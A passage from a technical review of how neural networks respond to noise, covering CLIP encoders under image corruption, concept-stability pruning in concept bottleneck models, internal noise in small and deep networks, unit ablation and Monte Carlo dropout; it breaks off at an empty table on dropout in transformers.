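Compression does not affect the CIFAR-10 comparison, because CIFAR-10-C stores its images uncompressed, and the measured 20.3 dB agrees with the value calculated from σ. The 47-point gap in this comparison is therefore the better evidence that dense noise can do more harm than sparse noise of equal strength, although it was measured on enlarged images with one encoder.

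### Why the earlier ranking was different

The ViT-B/16 in *HOLE* handled Gaussian noise far better than salt-and-pepper noise, but the salt-and-pepper noise was about three times as strong. Most of the advantage also disappeared when the Gaussian noise came from CIFAR-10-C. Differences in the strength of the noise and how it was applied may explain most of the apparent contradiction.

The encoder also affects robustness to noise. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the three CLIP-based models scored 40 to 44%, compared with 68.3% for the network in *HOLE*. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added Gaussian noise to ImageNet images and tested 1,174 pretrained vision models. Among eight versions of ViT-B/16, the four that began as CLIP models all fell in the accuracy ranking once the noise was added, while the four trained on labelled images without CLIP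 all rose.

They trace much of this to preprocessing, which subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another, about 0.27 for CLIP and 0.5 for most of the others. The smaller divisor nearly doubles both pixel errors and the contrast of the picture, so the arithmetic alone does not prove that the network becomes more fragile. A direct test is more convincing. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the original CLIP encoder to recognise cat and dog breeds, switching to a divisor of 0.5 raised its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 70.2% to 77.3%. The switch also helped the other CLIP models they tested on that task. This helps explain why CLIP is weak under Gaussian noise, but not why it copes better with salt-and-pepper noise, because the divisor enlarges both kinds of noise equally.

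### Keeping the stable concepts

Corruption changes some concepts' scores much more than others, and Zhang and colleagues used this to make the models slightly more robust. For each concept, they calculated d_k, the average absolute change in its score between clean and corrupted copies of training images, across all ten corruptions and five severities. In DCBM's ImageNet bank, most concepts had a d_k near 0.05, while the least stable reached about 0.12. They removed the concepts with the highest d_k and retrained the linear classifier on clean images.

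Post-hoc's concept scores on the bird photographs had no common scale, so d_k was first divided by the standard deviation of the concept's score on clean images. The number of concepts to keep was chosen to give the best accuracy on corrupted training images.

| Model and images | Concepts kept | Change on corrupted images, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 1,200 of 2,048 | +1.3 points |
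| Label-free, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | +1.1 |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | +0.7 |
| DCBM, CUB | 256 of 1,024 | +9.5 |
| Label-free, CUB | 206 of 329 | +3.2 |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 84 of 112 | +1.8 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points, except for Post-hoc on CUB, where it fell by 1.6. Models using random concept subsets of the same size never beat the original models on corrupted images, so having fewer concepts does not explain the gain. The method can also help with corruptions that were not used to calculate d_k. When Zhang and colleagues calculated d_k from nine corruptions and tested on the tenth, DCBM's average accuracy on CUB rose from 35.1% to 44.1%.

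The ImageNet gains are small compared with a loss of more than 22 points, as would be expected if most of the damage happens in the encoder, which this repair does not change. The larger gains on CUB fit the earlier sign that the concept layer adds to the loss there.

For DCBM, part of the benefit comes from crop size. Its stable concepts tend to come from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and its unstable ones from thin slivers. Shrinking the crops behind stable concepts until their short side was 16 pixels raised the median d_k from 0.044 to 0.106. With a bank of only 200 concepts, choosing by d_k beat a random choice by 4.7 points on corrupted ImageNet images. Choosing the largest crops, which requires no noise test, gave 2.5 of those points.

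*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) changes the last stage, replacing the weighted sum with a comparison between the whole list of concept scores and a typical list for each class. The comparison was more accurate than a linear classifier when the experimenters altered randomly chosen concepts, possibly because a weighted sum can magnify an error in one heavily weighted concept. Image noise is a harder test because it shifts many concepts at once.

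## Gaussian noise inside the network: small digit classifiers and deeper networks

In the CLIP models, image noise did most of its damage inside the encoder. Injecting noise directly into a network, at a known layer and strength, makes it easier to see which layers weaken the noise and which amplify it. This is also useful to engineers working on analog neural networks, where physical parts such as lasers or resistive memory cells do the arithmetic and each part adds a small random error.

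In small networks that imitate noisy hardware, noise does more harm when it enters an early layer, which suggests that it builds up on the way to the output. In a well-known test on a deeper network, noise faded from layer to layer. Both can be true, because noise can grow in absolute size while shrinking relative to the signal.

### Noise before and after the activation function

In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) trained small networks on the MNIST digits. The simplest has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units and ten outputs, and it classifies about 94% of test images correctly. Its hidden units use the sigmoid function, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. After training, they kept the weights fixed and added Gaussian noise to the hidden units, drawn separately for each unit and image.

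Noise after the activation function imitates an error in a unit's output:

a = φ(z)·(1 + √(2D_M) ξ_M) + √(2D_A) ξ_A.

Noise before it imitates an error in the unit's input:

a = φ( z·(1 + √(2D_M) ξ_M) + √(2D_A) ξ_A ).

Here ξ_M and ξ_A are independent standard normal draws, and D_M and D_A set the intensity of the multiplicative and additive noise. Each test used one of the two. Additive noise has variance 2D whatever the unit is doing, while multiplicative noise is proportional to the unit's own signal. (Unit dropout is multiplicative too, with a random on-off factor.)

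With noise after the activation function, accuracy barely changed until additive noise reached D = 0.01, and it fell to 31.6% at D = 1. With multiplicative noise, accuracy began to fall only at about D = 0.1 and was still 47.8% at D = 1. D = 1 is extreme because the noise's standard deviation is then 1.41, larger than the sigmoid's entire output range. The network stays above the 10% chance level only because each output sums over 20 units.

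Maksimov and colleagues conclude that multiplicative noise is less harmful than additive noise, but they compare the two at equal D, not at equal variance. The variance of the multiplicative noise is 2D times the mean squared activation, and sigmoid activations never exceed 1. At the same D, multiplicative noise has a quarter of the variance of additive noise for a unit with an output of 0.5, and almost none for a unit near zero. If the mean squared activation were 0.1, this difference in variance alone could explain why the decline starts at a D ten times higher with multiplicative noise.

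Noise before the activation function did much less harm, especially additive noise, because the sigmoid limits its variance. The sigmoid's slope, φ(z)(1 − φ(z)), is never more than 1/4, so weak noise passes through with at most 1/16 of its variance. When the noise is strong, the output still stays between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25, whereas additive noise after the sigmoid has a variance of 2 at D = 1.

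In this position the ranking was reversed, and multiplicative noise did more harm than additive noise. The likely reason is again the strength of the noise. The input z is a weighted sum with no upper limit, so z² can be well above 1, which makes multiplicative noise stronger than additive noise at the same D.

### How variance passes through a layer

Suppose each of N units carries independent noise of variance v. A unit in the next layer adds up their outputs with weights Wᵢⱼ, so the noise in its input has variance v·ΣWᵢⱼ², summed over the N units. Averaged over the next layer, this is v·N·η, where η is the mean squared weight. For weak noise the activation function is nearly a straight line, so it multiplies the variance by its squared slope. The whole step is

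v_next ≈ N·η·φ′(z)²·v.

*Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (Semenova, Larger and Brunner, 2021) derives a version that also covers multiplicative noise and noise shared by all units in a layer. This version's predictions agreed well with simulations of networks trained on digits, pictures of clothing and a chaotic time series.

Maksimov and colleagues also trained a five-layer network with three hidden layers of 20 units. The weights after its first, second and third hidden layers have N·η values of 13.3, 17.0 and 23.8. Their product is the variance that reaches the ten class scores per unit of variance injected. The last column also includes the sigmoid's maximum slope, 1/4.

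| Noise enters after | Weights alone | Weights and maximum slope |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | about 5,400 | 21 |
| Second hidden layer | 404 | 25 |
| Third hidden layer | 24 | 24 |

In the experiment, noise in the first hidden layer did the most harm and noise in the third did the least. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the weights. Every N·η is greater than 1, so the variance grows at each step, and earlier noise goes through more steps. This explanation corresponds to the middle column and omits the slope, which Semenova and colleagues included in their earlier formula. With the slope, the factors become 13.3/16 = 0.83 and 17.0/16 = 1.06, and the advantage of late noise disappears.

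The figures in the last column are also upper limits. A unit with an output of 0.9 has a slope of 0.09, which lets through about an eighth as much variance as the maximum slope. Noise from the first hidden layer passes through two sets of sigmoids and noise from the third passes through none, so realistic slopes would weaken the early noise even further.

The mismatch is clearer in a wider network, with hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 units. Its N·η values are 8.9, 5.1 and 6.8, so the variance factors are at most 1.2, 2.2 and 6.8 for noise in the first, second and third hidden layers. Noise in the first layer should therefore reach the scores with less than a fifth of the variance of noise in the third, but it did more harm in the experiment.

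The estimate is better at explaining why the wide network tolerates more noise. Wider layers have smaller weights, and sums over many units average out independent errors. But it does not explain why noise in early layers does more harm.

It leaves out the loss of signal. At D = 1, noise in the first hidden layer of the 20-unit network reaches the next layer's inputs with a standard deviation of about 5.2. A unit whose clean input is 2 normally outputs 0.88, but under this noise its average output is only about 0.64, more than 60% closer to the neutral value of 0.5. Noise in the last hidden layer doesn't weaken the signal this way, because the class scores are plain weighted sums, so their averages stay the same.

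The estimate also treats errors in later layers as independent, although all units in the second hidden layer take input from the same 20 noisy units. Training may have tuned each layer's weights to the patterns that the layer before it produces most strongly, and those weights would then amplify the correlated errors more than the formula predicts. Measuring the noise in the class scores at small D would help separate the two explanations, since sigmoids lose little signal under weak noise.

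Semenova and colleagues suggest keeping the slope of the activation function below 1 so that noise stops building up. They showed this for networks in which every weight is 1/N. With a maximum slope of 1, the variance stayed nearly constant through 12 layers, and with a slope of 1.5 it grew before levelling off. In a trained network the weights also matter, and by the approximation above, N·η·φ′² has to be below 1. For the standard sigmoid, this holds whenever N·η is below 16.

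### Averaging over copies, and errors that units share

A direct remedy is to replace each noisy unit with m copies that receive the same input, and to average their outputs. If the copies have independent noise of variance 2D, the average has variance

(1/m²)·m·2D = 2D/m.

Semenova and Brunner (2022), in *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks*, derive this result and a √m improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio. (Maksimov and colleagues mistakenly cite the same paper for a reduction by m².) Three copies therefore cut the standard deviation by 42%, but require three times the hardware.

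Semenova and Brunner (2024), in *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification*, tested up to 20 copies of each unit without retraining the network. With ten copies, accuracy held up even at a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Maksimov and colleagues used three copies in their five-layer network, which brought accuracy almost back to its noise-free level when the noise came before the activation function. When the noise came after the activation function, copying the noisy layer helped less in early layers than in late ones, and they recommend copying the units in all later layers too.

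Copies do not help when all the units in a layer receive the same error, for example from a fluctuating power supply. Independent errors add variance 2D·ΣW² to a class score, while a shared additive error adds 2D·(ΣW)², which is zero if the positive and negative weights cancel and can be very large if they do not.

Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, describe two convolutional digit classifiers that scored 92.3% and 92.1% on clean test images. The classifiers' average variance factors were similar for independent noise, at about 4,900 and 5,200, but were about 248,000 and 74,000 for shared noise. This threefold difference was not reflected in their clean accuracy. It may not mean a threefold difference in harm, because a shared error that moves all ten scores equally leaves the prediction unchanged.

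An extra unit can cancel shared additive noise. It receives no input, so its output contains only the noise, and its outgoing weight to each class is minus the sum of the other units' weights to that class. When Semenova and Brunner first tried these weights, accuracy no longer depended on the noise but was permanently lower, because a sigmoid with zero input outputs 0.5 and this constant shifted the scores. Holding the extra unit at a large negative input brought its output close to zero and restored the noise-free accuracy. Simple subtraction increases independent noise, however, because the extra unit adds its own.

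Training can also produce this kind of tolerance. *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (Kolesnikov and Semenova, 2025) reports that digit networks trained with shared additive noise kept nearly the same accuracy even when tested with stronger noise. One way to achieve this is to give all the classes nearly equal sums of outgoing weights. Training with independent additive noise at D = 0.1 also helped. The resulting network was as accurate as a normally trained one when tested without noise, at close to 90%, and more accurate when tested with it.

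### Noise levels in hardware, and noisy weights

All of these accuracies come from computer simulations, although the types of noise come from an optical device. Semenova and Brunner report that the largest noise intensity in that device was about 0.001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.045. D = 1 is a thousand times as intense. Since the digit networks hardly lose accuracy below D = 0.01, the measured noise would make little difference to them. The simulations at high D are better read as stress tests or as a guide to much noisier devices.

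Noise in the weights is a separate problem for analog chips that store each weight as a physical quantity. If every weight has an independent error of variance s², a unit's input has an error of variance s²·Σaⱼ², where the aⱼ are the activations of the previous layer. For example, with 20 units active at 0.5, weight errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 produce an input error with a standard deviation of about 0.22. For a given image, noisy weights therefore act like additive noise before the activation function, which was the mildest case in the simulations.

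The equivalence is limited because Maksimov and colleagues drew new noise for every image, whereas an error made when writing a weight into memory can stay the same for all images. Such an error may push the same images towards the same wrong class each time, and averaging repeated runs would not remove it. Accuracy under fresh noise therefore gives little information about how much chips of the same design will differ.

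### Noise that fades with depth

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of a VGG-19 network that classified 92.45% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. The noise had a norm equal to 10% of that of the layer's original input. They measured the relative error at every later layer and found that it fell rapidly with depth.

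Their explanation uses the fact that a weight matrix M has a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular directions, and stretches each by its own factor sᵢ. Gaussian noise spreads its squared length about evenly over all of these directions, so M multiplies the squared length of the noise by the average of sᵢ². M multiplies the squared length of a signal by more than this average if the signal lies mainly along the directions with the largest factors.

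For example, take a layer with 100 singular directions, of which four have a factor of 5 and the other 96 have a factor of 1. The average of sᵢ² is 1.96, so the noise becomes 1.4 times as long. A signal confined to the four strong directions becomes 5 times as long. Noise that began at 10% of the signal's length is therefore 2.8% of it after the layer, even though the noise itself has grown.

Arora and colleagues express this as a noise sensitivity. For a matrix M and an input x, with standard Gaussian noise scaled by the length of x, the expected squared relative error of the output is exactly

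‖M‖_F²·‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²,

where ‖M‖_F² is the sum of all the squared weights, which equals the sum of sᵢ². The numerator contains the same sum of squared weights as the N·η calculation for the digit networks. The denominator is new, and it measures what the layer does to the signal. An N·η of 13.3 is therefore compatible with noise that fades in relative terms, provided the signal grows by more.

Random weights provide much less of this protection. Arora and colleagues measured the inverse square root of the noise sensitivity, which they call the layer cushion. Training increased it drastically in VGG-19, especially from layer 8 upwards. They also trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels. It learned all of its training labels but scored 9.86% on validation images, which is chance level. Its cushions were smaller than those of an AlexNet trained on the correct labels, which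 scored 77.22%. So the alignment between signal and strong directions seems to come from learning regularities in the images, not just from fitting the training set.

The two groups also worked at very different noise levels. If the root-mean-square activation in a digit network's hidden layer is 0.5, noise at 10% of the signal corresponds to D ≈ 0.001. At that intensity the digit networks barely lose accuracy either. Early noise harms them at much higher D, where sigmoids saturate. VGG-19 has a further advantage because its units replace negative numbers with zero, so the signal can keep growing from layer to layer, whereas a sigmoid's output cannot exceed 1.

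### A deeper network in which noise grew

Noise does not always fade relative to the signal in deep networks. In *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, Eftekhari and Papyan (2025) ran a similar test on an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. The network uses batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each channel's activations to a standard mean and variance. The size of the added noise averaged about 40% of the mean absolute activation. The table shows the relative error in later layers, calculated from absolute differences.

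| Noise enters at | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.160 | 0.266 | 0.390 | 1.002 |
| Layer 5 | | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.201 |
| Layer 9 | | | 0.060 | 0.117 |
| Layer 13 | | | | 0.203 |

Noise added at layer 1 fell from about 0.40 to 0.16 by layer 5, then grew until it was as large as the signal at layer 17. Noise added at layers 5 and 9 also fell and then grew, but ended well below its starting level. So a network can weaken noise over the first few layers and then amplify what is left. Noise added at the first layer did by far the most damage, as in the digit networks, though here damage is measured by error in the activations rather than by accuracy.

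The disagreement with the VGG-19 result may come partly from how signal is defined. Batch normalization subtracts each channel's average, so the relative error leaves out any constant part of the activations. Removing a shared part of the CLIP embeddings similarly made their changes look larger. The noise was also about four times as strong, relative to the signal, as in the test by Arora and colleagues.

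Eftekhari and Papyan ran the test to evaluate a new normalization method, which reshapes activations to follow a normal distribution more closely. With this method, the error from first-layer noise rose only from 0.044 at layer 5 to 0.211 at layer 17. But the method also adds Gaussian noise to the activations during training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from the reshaping.

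### Noise shaped like real changes

If the direction of noise determines how far it spreads through a network, two noises of equal strength can have very different effects. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used this to make a network more robust in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and usually added noise to the activations of its second layer.

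They first ran clean and altered versions of the training pictures through the network and recorded how the activations changed. They then calculated a covariance matrix for the layer's units from these differences. The shaped noise was Gaussian with this covariance, while the unshaped noise was independent across units, with equal variance in each. Both had the same average variance per unit.

Preble and colleagues then froze the network up to the noisy layer and retrained all the later layers on clean pictures with the noise switched on. The noise-free comparison network went through the same retraining without noise. The protection therefore comes from training with noise, and the experiment does not show what the same noise would do to a network left unchanged.

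The main text reports 55% accuracy with shaped noise, 24% with unshaped noise and 0% without noise against AutoPGD, a version of the projected gradient descent attack, at a strength of 0.166. But the paper's table lists 33%, 4% and 0% at a strength of 0.16. Elsewhere the paper reports about 55% with shaped noise and 26% with unshaped noise at a strength of 0.10, so the figures in the main text probably belong to that weaker attack. Shaped noise has a large advantage in both sets of figures.

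The advantage of shaped noise depends on the layer. With noise in the first layer and an attack strength of 0.10, accuracy was 50% with unshaped noise and 49% with shaped noise. Uncorrelated noise with a different variance for each unit gave 56%.

Shaped noise also helped against random corruptions. At severity 4, the network with shaped noise scored 82% on pictures with Gaussian noise, compared with 62% with unshaped internal noise and 59% with no internal noise. For salt-and-pepper noise the figures were 82%, 69% and 57%. The covariance for each test came from the same corruption as the test, so the shaped noise carried information about the test that the unshaped noise lacked. For most natural corruptions, a covariance from a different corruption gave little or no benefit, but a covariance from either Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise protected well against the other. These two noises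 apparently move the second layer's activations in similar directions, at least in this small network.

Internal noise protected the network, but stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Ordinary adversarial training also worked better against attacks. Under ordinary projected gradient descent at a strength of 0.1, it gave 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for shaped noise. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept, not a competitive defence.

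## Switching units off at test time: ablation and Monte Carlo dropout

Unit dropout began as a training method. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) switched off a random set of units at each training step to keep units from depending too closely on one another. Most users turn dropout off once training ends, but switching units off in a trained network can show how much the network relies on individual units. Some researchers also do this to estimate how much to trust a particular prediction, which is more controversial.

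### Dropout as multiplicative noise

With the usual rescaling, dropout at rate p turns an activation a into 0 with probability p and into a/(1−p) otherwise. The average stays at a, and the variance is

a²/(1−p) − a² = a²·p/(1−p).

For a = 2 and p = 0.2, the output is 0 one time in five and 2.5 the rest of the time, which gives a variance of 1.

Gaussian noise with σ = 1 has the same variance at this unit, but it also disturbs silent units, which dropout leaves at zero. Suppose a layer has 25 units at 2 and 75 silent ones. Dropout at p = 0.2 adds a total variance of 25, while Gaussian noise with σ = 1 adds 100. Lowering σ to 0.5 makes the totals equal, but three quarters of the Gaussian variance is then in the silent units.

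Without rescaling, the average drops to (1−p)a, or 1.6 in the example, and the variance is a²·p(1−p), or 0.64. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) uses this version in its analysis. The mean squared change is 0.8, smaller than with rescaling, but the signal weakens at every layer. After three layers at p = 0.2 it is down to roughly half, while the offsets b(ℓ) keep their full size. This resembles the dimming caused by pixel dropout.

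The harm also depends on how many units contribute to a result. If k units contribute equally to a sum, rescaled dropout gives the sum a relative standard deviation of √(p/((1−p)k)). At p = 0.2, that is 50% for one unit and 5% for a hundred.

### Memorized labels make networks fragile

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used this kind of test to compare networks that had learned real regularities with networks that had memorized their training data. They forced memorization by shuffling some or all of the training labels. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

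They then set units to zero in random order (ablation) and tracked accuracy as the number of missing units grew. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map (one filter's output across the image), and they removed maps only from the last three layers. They measured accuracy on the training images, because no network can predict shuffled labels for new images. Each curve therefore starts near 100% and ends at chance. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although those with more wrong labels did not always lose it before those with fewer.

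Ablation tests one unit at a time, so it might miss a network's sensitivity to particular combinations of units. To check this, Morcos and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every unit in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, scaled to how much that unit's activation normally varies. The networks trained on shuffled labels were again consistently more sensitive.

They explain this by the capacity needed to store unrelated facts, which is greater than that needed to store a rule. A memorizing network uses more of its possible directions, so a random disturbance is more likely to affect one of them. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that an AlexNet trained on shuffled labels damped noise less well. But memorized images may also lie closer to the decision boundary, in which case any disturbance would cause more errors, however many directions the network uses. The ablation curves cannot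 distinguish between these explanations.

The link with generalization also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The 200 networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The learning rate could have affected both robustness and accuracy, so the experiment does not show that reliance on few units causes poor generalization.

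A correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy may be enough for choosing between networks. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with 96 different settings and measured the area under each network's ablation curve. This area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they picked the setting with the largest area from random groups of 48, it was the best setting 13% of the time and among the best five 83% of the time, compared with about 2% and 10% for a random choice. The method needs no labelled images beyond the training set, which helps when labels are scarce.

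### Zero or the average?

Removing a unit means fixing its output at a constant value. In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing feature maps at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. This is surprising because the average is the constant that gives the smallest mean squared change.

One possible reason is that zero is a normal value for many units. For example, if a unit outputs 5 on a tenth of images and 0 on the rest, setting it to zero leaves its output unchanged on 90% of images and gives a mean squared change of 2.5. Setting it to its average of 0.5 gives a slightly smaller mean squared change of 2.25 but changes its output on every image. The CLIP models similarly lost more accuracy to dense noise than to sparse noise of about the same strength.

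### What dropout and batch normalization do to the curves

Dropout protected networks against the loss of units only up to the rate used in training. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on both true and shuffled labels. All lost very little training accuracy until the share of units switched off reached their dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon lost accuracy, while those trained on true labels held up much better, and about equally well regardless of dropout rate.

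Copying could produce this pattern. If a network stores a memorized fact in three separate units, a dropout rate of 0.3 removes all three only 2.7% of the time, so training puts little pressure on the network to make a fourth copy. Removing 70% of units eliminates all three copies 34% of the time. This redundancy is specific to one type of noise at one strength, like the tolerance that Geirhos and colleagues' networks learned for the noise they were trained on.

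Batch normalization had a broader effect. Although it does not switch any units off, CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were substantially more robust to ablation than networks trained without it.

### Do class-selective units matter more?

Researchers often try to understand a network by looking for units that respond to one class, such as a "cat unit". Morcos and colleagues tested whether such units are especially important. They defined a unit's selectivity as

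(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit active for only one.

Highly selective units were no more important than others. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. Depth may account for part of the negative correlation, since selectivity was higher in later layers while ablation did more harm in early ones. But most of the correlation came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Batch normalization made feature maps less selective, which led Morcos and colleagues to suggest that high selectivity may even be harmful.

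Overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to a single class. If removing a unit destroyed a network's ability to recognise one of ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that some units matter a lot for particular classes, though such units can matter little for the network as a whole. Individual units were also more specialised than random combinations of units, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.

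Redundancy is also a problem, because if two units carry the same information, removing either one alone does nothing, and both look useless until they are removed together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews the follow-up work and attributes the conflicting results to reliance on single-unit ablation. One study replicated the finding of Morcos and colleagues. Another confirmed it for single units, but its cumulative ablations suggested that selectivity is beneficial. A third found that units selective for edge orientation matter more than unselective ones. The review also notes that ablation can only show what a trained network uses, not what it needed in order to learn.

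### Reading disagreement as uncertainty

Monte Carlo dropout applies the same disturbance for a different purpose. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on after training and running each input through the network T times, with a fresh random set of units off in each pass. The average of the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T is the prediction, and their variance,

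(1/T)·Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T)·Σ ŷₜ)²,

measures the network's uncertainty. When the output is a number rather than a class, they add a constant for random error in the data. For classes, one simple measure is the share of passes that disagree with the most common answer. If 60 of 100 passes give "5", that share is 0.4.

They demonstrated the method on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, with dropout (p = 0.5) before the last layer. They gave it 12 images of the digit 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran 100 passes on each image. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the images it classified as 5, the score for that class varied widely from pass to pass. A single pass could have given 5 with high confidence, but the spread across passes showed that a person should check the image.

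The theoretical case for the method comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian would not settle on one set of weights but would keep a probability distribution over all possible weights given the training data, called the posterior, and average the predictions over it. For a neural network this is far too hard to compute. The standard shortcut, variational inference, picks a simpler family of distributions and finds the member q closest to the posterior by minimizing

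−(average over q of log p(data | weights)) + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term rewards fitting the data. The second penalizes distance from the prior, which is the distribution assumed before seeing any data.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a family of distributions in which each weight matrix is a fixed matrix with randomly chosen columns set to zero, so drawing a sample is the same as switching off random units. Estimating the first term with one random draw per training example gives the ordinary training loss under dropout, and the second term is approximately the usual penalty on large weights. Training a network with dropout therefore fits q, and repeated dropout passes at test time draw samples from it. Gal and Ghahramani also show that the model being approximated is a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

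On all ten numerical datasets tested, the method assigned higher probability to the correct answers than two earlier Bayesian methods did.

### Does the spread measure ignorance?

A good measure of uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the dropout spread stays the same if every training example appears a thousand times instead of once. Training minimizes an average over the data, and this duplication does not change that average. They call the case "somewhat contrived", but it shows the underlying problem, that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

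Suppose a network has to learn a single number, 10, from noisy measurements. It has one hidden unit with activation 1, an output weight w, and rescaled dropout at p = 0.2. The squared error is smallest at w = 8, where the output is 10 in 80% of passes and 0 in the rest, giving a standard deviation of 4. With 100 identical units sharing the task, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5. The spread in this example depends on the dropout rate and the width of the network, not on the number of measurements.

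In real networks the data have some influence, because they shape the weights. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks at p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 and found that the spreads differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) offers another answer to the objection by learning the dropout rate, and reports that uncertainty then falls as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but note that it doesn't guarantee how close the approximation gets to the exact Bayesian answer. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout gave the true model zero probability on problems simple enough to solve exactly.

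Uncertainty should also grow where training data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this by fitting a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with none in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a fully Bayesian network both became less certain in the gap, but the dropout spread stayed nearly constant. Pooling networks trained from different random starting weights widened the spread in the gap, but this loses the main advantage of Monte Carlo dropout, which is that it requires training only one network.

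Gal and Ghahramani, however, had seen the spread grow when a network extrapolated far beyond its data on atmospheric carbon dioxide. The formula for multiplicative noise may explain both results. Dropout variance is proportional to a², so the spread grows where activations are large. In a network whose units have no upper limit, activations tend to grow as the input moves far outside the training range, but they need not grow in a gap between familiar inputs. In Gal and Ghahramani's networks with bounded units, the spread stayed bounded far from the data, which fits this account. If the account is right, the spread partly measures the size of the signal and can stay small where the network lacks data but the signal is its normal size.

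### Adding dropout to a network trained without it

Many networks were never trained with dropout, and the Bayesian argument does not cover them because their training did not fit the weights to q. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) studies whether the method can still work on such networks for regression. This is difficult because a high dropout rate quickly ruins the predictions, while a low rate makes their spread far smaller than the actual errors.

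Their solution is to use a low rate and enlarge the spread. For each candidate rate they run the network on validation data, which it did not train on, and calculate

C = the average of ε²/s²,

where ε is the error on one example and s² is its dropout variance. They multiply every variance by C, then choose the rate with the lowest average of ½·ε²/(C·s²) + ½·log(C·s²). This score penalizes both unexpected errors and needlessly wide estimates. If squared errors are typically nine times the dropout variance, C is about 9 and the standard deviations triple. The overall size of the uncertainty then comes from measured errors, and dropout only determines which inputs count as more uncertain than others.

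Injected dropout gave well-calibrated uncertainty estimates on eight small numerical datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. Its predictions were also more accurate on average than those of networks trained with dropout, but the networks were so small that training with dropout made them underfit.

Counting people in surveillance images was harder. A convolutional network's error grew exponentially over the range of dropout rates used on the small data sets, so Ledda and colleagues used only rates between 0.001 and 0.01. Rescaling greatly improved the score, but calibration remained poor. The average gap between the intervals' stated coverage and the share of true values that fell inside them was above 0.3 in most cases, where intervals that never contained the true value would have a gap of 0.5. Adjusting C until over- and underconfidence balanced out brought the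 intervals much closer to their stated coverage and only slightly worsened the score.

The results support injected dropout as a low-effort addition to a network used on familiar data, if there is validation data for setting C. They don't show that it can detect unfamiliar inputs. Ledda and colleagues leave that, and the use of injected dropout in classifiers, to future work.

### Dropout passes in transformers

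Recent work applies Monte Carlo dropout to language models, where the choice of dropout rates is still largely arbitrary. *UAT-LITE* (2026) uses 0.1 for word embeddings, 0.2 for attention layers and 0.3 for feed-forward layers. Caiado and Hahsler made the broadest comparison (*Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, 2026), testing 19 transformers of at most 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned each model on 800 yes-or-no questions and tested it on 200 others, with 100 passes per setting. Half the questions, labelled "memory", asked whether an answer matched a factual question, and the other half, labelled "reasoning", asked whether a sentence was a plausible continuation of a scene.

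| Dropout rate (attention / feed-forward) | "Memory" accuracy | "Reasoning" accuracy |
|---|---|---|
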